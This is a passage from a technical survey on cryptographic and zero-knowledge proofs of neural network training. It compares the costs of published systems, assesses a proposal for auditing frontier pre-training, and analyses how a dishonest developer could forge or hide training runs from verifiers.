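If the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the prover used 2 twice and 3 once, both sides are 2/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 3). If the prover had used 7, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(X − 7) and the right side would have no such term. The two sides would then agree at only a few values of X, so a test at one random value would almost certainly expose the false entry. The same method can check that a remainder is in the allowed range.

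### Joining the steps

A separate proof for every step would be cumbersome for a long run. If each of 78,000 steps came with a 1.63-megabyte proof that took 0.13 seconds to check, the verifier would receive 127 gigabytes of proofs and spend nearly three hours checking them.

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues avoid this with recursion in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Checking a proof is a short computation, so the prover can prove that it carried out the check correctly. After step k + 1, it makes one proof that this step followed the rules and that the proof for the first k steps was valid. The last proof therefore covers the whole run, and neither its size nor the time to check it depends on the number of steps. The prover does not have to fix that number in advance.

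*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) applies recursion to differentially private training, which adds random noise to the gradients to protect the privacy of the people in the data. Its proofs are 3 to 4 kilobytes and take 2 to 5 milliseconds to verify. Sun and colleagues combine the proofs for different layers and steps without following the order of training, so a prover that has saved the intermediate results can work on many steps at once.

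### What the built systems cost

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, proved a complete training run for logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input feature. The training data had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Later systems cover neural networks but report the cost of proving a single step. VeriLoRA, a 2026 system, handles models with up to 13 billion weights, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. It proves fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that keeps the model's own weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones.

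| System | Model | Weights | Prover's time | Proof size | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | About 1,000 | Under 10 minutes for the run, plus about an hour of preparation | Under 350 MB | Under 30 seconds, plus about an hour of preparation |
| Sun and colleagues | Eight-layer network | 10 million | Under 1 second per step | – | – |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11, an image classifier | 10 million | 15 minutes per step | 1.63 MB | 0.13 seconds |
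| Li and Fan | Recurrent network for text | 12 million | 70 seconds per step | 0.165 MB | 0.02 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | OPT-13B, a language model | 13 billion, mostly fixed | About 250 seconds per step | – | – |

In the recursive systems, verifying a proof takes very little work, but generating one takes so much that it is the main obstacle. For VGG-11, Abbaszadeh and colleagues' prover needs 15 minutes for each training step on a batch of 16 images. If the images have 32 × 32 pixels, like those in CIFAR-10, the network needs about 300 million operations to classify one image and about three times as many to train on it, so a step takes about 15 billion operations. An ordinary processor that performs 100 billion operations per second would finish the step in 0.15 seconds, so the proof takes about 6,000 times as long. For a graphics processor that performs 10 trillion operations per second,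 the ratio is about 600,000. Training this network for 200 epochs on 50,000 images takes 625,000 steps, and proving them all at this rate would take almost 18 years.

At that rate, one machine proves about 16 million training operations per second. Proving the example run of 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take a million such machines about 13,000 years.

The approach of Sun and colleagues is much faster. According to a later version of their paper, it proves a step with 64 examples in less than a second. If the network uses each weight once per example, such a step takes about 3.8 billion operations. At one second per step of this size, proving the example run would take about 56 million years on one graphics processor. Training would take about 540 chip-years on chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 20 days on 10,000 chips. The proof would take about 5,600 years on 10,000 graphics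 processors, roughly 100,000 times as long as the training.

Newer chips would shorten the proof, and specialised software might too, but a factor of 100,000 is a large gap to close. *Training Witnesses* describes such proofs as usually too slow to be practical, and *OVIG* describes them as costly and hard to deploy for large models.

### Proving something about the finished model

A prover can save most of this computation by proving less. For a convex problem, whose loss has a single lowest point, it can prove that the final weights are close to that point without proving each training step. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proof of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025) takes this approach. This proof suits someone who wants to know that the model fits the committed data well. It doesn't show how the prover found the weights, and deep networks have no single lowest point to compare their weights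 with.

For language models, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only how well a finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test sequences, so the developer cannot adjust the model to the test. The developer then proves the committed model's loss on those sequences. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, the one-time commitment takes two to three and a half minutes, and each proof for a 512-token sequence takes another 41 to 59 seconds. For a model with 13 billion weights, each proof takes 131 seconds. Liang and colleagues measured the operations separately on made-up numbers and added up the times, so a complete proof of a real model may take longer.

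Despite the system's name, the proof covers no training step, and it would be equally valid for stolen weights. But it could help with Choi and colleagues' memorisation tests, described in the previous section. These need only the model's loss on chosen examples at successive checkpoints, which a developer could prove without handing over the weights. With 100 examples per segment and comparison samples of the same size, a transcript of 1,000 segments needs about 400,000 proofs. At 131 seconds each, that is about 600 days on one graphics processor, or six days on 100.

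### A proposal for frontier pre-training

Shavit wrote in 2023 that cryptographic proofs could not efficiently cover long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights. Baker and colleagues later estimated that proving a run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as training. In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued that these judgements are right about existing systems, which convert the whole computation to fixed-point numbers and prove all of it, but not about cryptographic proofs in general. Their proposal for the initial training of a model like Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, has five parts:

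1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a complete description of a training step.
2. It trains with software that always adds numbers in the same order. At every step it publishes hashes of six arrays of intermediate results per layer.
3. A device that belongs to the auditor records and hashes the traffic between the developer's machines.
4. Once the developer has committed to the record, the auditor reveals a random seed that selects steps, arrays and individual numbers to check.
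5. The developer repeats the selected computations on its own chips and proves that the selected numbers follow from the committed inputs.

The proofs cover the floating-point arithmetic that the chips actually perform. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and significant digits. To multiply 1.5 × 2³ by 1.25 × 2⁻¹, a chip multiplies 1.5 by 1.25, adds 3 and −1, and gets 1.875 × 2². It then rounds the digits if there are too many. The proof expresses each of these operations as a few equations between whole numbers, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect about 90 equations for one multiplication and the addition that follows it.

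The auditor checks a sample of 4,605 entries from each matrix product, because Freivalds' test, the obvious method, fails when the chip rounds. If 1 per cent of the entries are false, the chance of missing them all is about 10⁻²⁰. Most of the savings come from this sampling, since the developer proves only the entries that the auditor picks.

The proposal combines a few measurements with many estimates:

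| Quantity | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training time for exact repeatability | 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 8.2% with 8,192 | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight chips |
| Extra training time for hashing | 0.5–1.5% | Projected from a test program |
| Equations per multiplication and addition | 90 | Estimated, with a range of 50 to 150 |
| Equations that one chip can prove per second | 1 million | Assumed from existing software |
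| Proof of one full training step | 7 hours on 1,024 chips, about $14,000 | Calculated from the estimates |
| All proofs for a run of 100,000 steps | $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget | Calculated for a chosen mix of checks |
| Time until a working prototype | 36 months | Projected |

The measurements of repeatability leave out tensor parallelism, a common arrangement in which several chips share the work of one layer. For the communication it requires, the repeatable settings in their tests lost 64 to 89 per cent of the available bandwidth. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose custom software to avoid most of that loss. They call a proof of the backward pass in floating-point arithmetic the riskiest part of the plan, because nobody has yet produced one even for a network with a million weights. (Abbaszadeh and colleagues' proof for 10 million weights uses fixed-point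 numbers.)

The estimate of seven hours also assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens. Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or about 16 trillion tokens at 6N FLOP per token. If the run had 100,000 steps, as in the cost calculation, each step would use about 160 million tokens. Every entry of a weight gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so the proof for one sampled entry would have to cover 160 million terms instead of 2,048. The auditor would have to accept proofs that take much more computation or sample within the batch as well, which makes small deviations easier to hide.

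### What sampled proofs can miss

Sampling works well against a developer who breaks the rules throughout a run. If the developer trained on twice as much data as it committed to, half of its inputs would be missing from the committed data set, and seven random checks would find at least one of them with 99 per cent probability. If it added only 1 per cent, the auditor would need about 460 checks for the same probability. Extra training steps are easier to find, because the auditor's device can count the rounds of communication between the machines and compare the total with the declared number of steps.

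A single false step is much harder to catch. A developer could train a forbidden model on undeclared chips and load its weights into the monitored machines during one step of a declared run. The step count would still be correct, because the forbidden training ran elsewhere. The proposed mix has about 10,600 checks for 100,000 steps. If the auditor spread them evenly, and any check of the false step exposed it, the developer would still escape about 90 per cent of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme's chance of catching one carefully chosen false step is only about the fraction of steps checked, so they call it "detection-grade".

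A complete proof would need to cover every step. At $14,000 per step, proving 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget, even with the small batch and sampling inside each step.

Exact proofs also create a problem for honest developers, because chips occasionally make errors without reporting them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run of this size would contain between 100 and 1,000 such errors. If 1,000 of the 100,000 steps contained an error and the auditor demanded full proofs of ten random steps, an honest developer would have about a 10 per cent chance of failing to prove at least one. The auditor could forgive occasional failures, but a dishonest developer could then pass off a false step as a chip error.

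The proposal does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. For reinforcement learning, the developer would commit to the random seeds used to generate the model's attempts, so a proof could cover both the attempts and the updates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics and coding.

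### What a complete proof establishes

Suppose a developer has proved every step, as Abbaszadeh and colleagues' system allows for small networks. The proof then establishes the following statement about the committed data D, starting weights W₀ and final weights W_T:

The prover knows weights W₁, …, W_T₋₁ such that Wᵢ = F(Wᵢ₋₁, Dᵢ) for every step i,

where F is the declared training step and Dᵢ is the batch for step i. A prover that doesn't know such weights cannot produce a valid proof unless it breaks the cryptography or has extraordinary luck. Liang and colleagues calculate a security level of about 127 bits for their own proofs, which means that an attack would take around 2¹²⁷ operations. Invalid spoofs are therefore infeasible, even those with a single jump.

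This guarantee depends on F being the computation that produced the weights. If the developer trained with floating-point numbers and the proof uses fixed-point numbers, the two calculations diverge, and no honest proof will end at the real weights. The developer could train in fixed-point arithmetic from the start, or prove a looser statement in which each step only has to come within a tolerance of F. But even a perfect proof of the looser statement would allow the attack of Fang and colleagues, whose false checkpoints moved in steps smaller than the tolerance.

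The statement also leaves out how and when the prover found the weights and how much computation it used. A prover could take the weights of a forbidden model as W₀ and declare a million steps on an encyclopaedia with a learning rate of 10⁻⁹. With a scale of 65,536, the smallest possible change to a fixed-point weight is about 0.000015. If the gradients are below 1,000, every update is smaller than 0.000001 and rounds to zero. The run then ends with exactly the weights it started from, and the proof is still valid because each step is correct.

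The table shows what a verifier needs in addition to a complete proof.

| What the prover does | Does the proof prevent it? | What else the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Joins weights that no training connects | Yes | Nothing |
| Presents the target weights as the random start of a run with no steps | No | Starting weights from a certified seed |
| Starts from the target weights with a near-zero learning rate | No | Starting weights from a certified seed |
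| Cuts a long run into several short ones | No | A certified seed for each run |
| Looks for other data that lead to the target weights | No | A commitment to data and settings before training, or a seed computed from them |
| Trains a second model and reports that one | No | A record of the target weights, or an account of all the computation |
| Reports nothing | No | Inspections of chips and data centres |

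Advance commitment prevents a developer from choosing the data after seeing the weights only if the verifier knows that training had not yet happened. A developer could train a forbidden model in secret, then commit to the encyclopaedia and the tiny learning rate, and begin the declared run from the forbidden weights. The commitment would come before the declared run, and every step of that run would follow the plan. A verifier might reject such a small learning rate, but certified starting weights are more reliable, because a run that starts from fresh random weights and barely changes them will end near those weights rather than the forbidden ones.

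The prover must also be unable to choose the seed freely, because it could otherwise try seeds until one produced noise that suited it. Abdolmaleki and colleagues therefore tie the seed to the particular run.

### Exact arithmetic and the search for other data

Choi and colleagues argue that a forger won't find a suitable seed by trial and error, because training is as likely to end at any reordering of the target's hidden units as at the target itself. A complete proof also strengthens this argument, because if every step has to be exact, the forger can no longer use the verifier's tolerance to push the run towards the target.

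When the final weights must match exactly, the reordered versions of the target also no longer have to lie far apart. They only have to differ, which they do as long as no two units in the layer have identical weights. Fixed-point arithmetic helps here too, because whole numbers have the same sum in any order. Reordering the units at the start therefore reorders the final weights in exactly the same way, provided that the program rounds only after each sum.

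For a layer of 100 different units, a data set with a fresh random seed leads to the target with a probability of at most 1/100!, or about 1 in 9 × 10¹⁵⁷. A forger who tried 10⁴⁰ data sets would have about a 1 in 10¹¹⁸ chance of succeeding. This bound holds even if the forger designs the data for this purpose, because the forger has to choose the data before learning the starting weights.

This is an outline of a security proof, and it holds only under several conditions. The seed has to depend on the settings as well as the data. The verifier has to exclude training methods that treat some units differently from others, such as one that pulls each weight towards a chosen value. The hash function and the generator of the starting weights have to behave like random oracles. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to proofs about floating-point arithmetic, because reordering the units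 changes the order in which a chip adds numbers, which changes the rounding.

### What "no provably secure construction" means

In Shavit's terms, a protocol needs a small J, the verifier's time, and a large F, the time needed to produce a spoof. In Abbaszadeh and colleagues' system, J is 0.13 seconds for a network with 10 million weights. For invalid spoofs, F is limited only by the strength of the cryptography. The system alone has no comparable guarantee against valid spoofs, although certified seeds could add one under the conditions above. Integrity is therefore provable at small scale, in the sense that each step of an accepted transcript follows from the one before.

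For a frontier model, a complete proof with current systems would take on the order of 100,000 times as much computation as the training. The proposal that needs less computation covers only a sample of the steps, and nobody has built it. Its guarantee against invalid spoofs is statistical, so a forger who inserts one well-placed false step would usually pass. No published scheme lets a verifier establish, with a practical amount of computation, that the transcript of a frontier run is the original, and even a complete proof would not reveal a run that the developer never declared.
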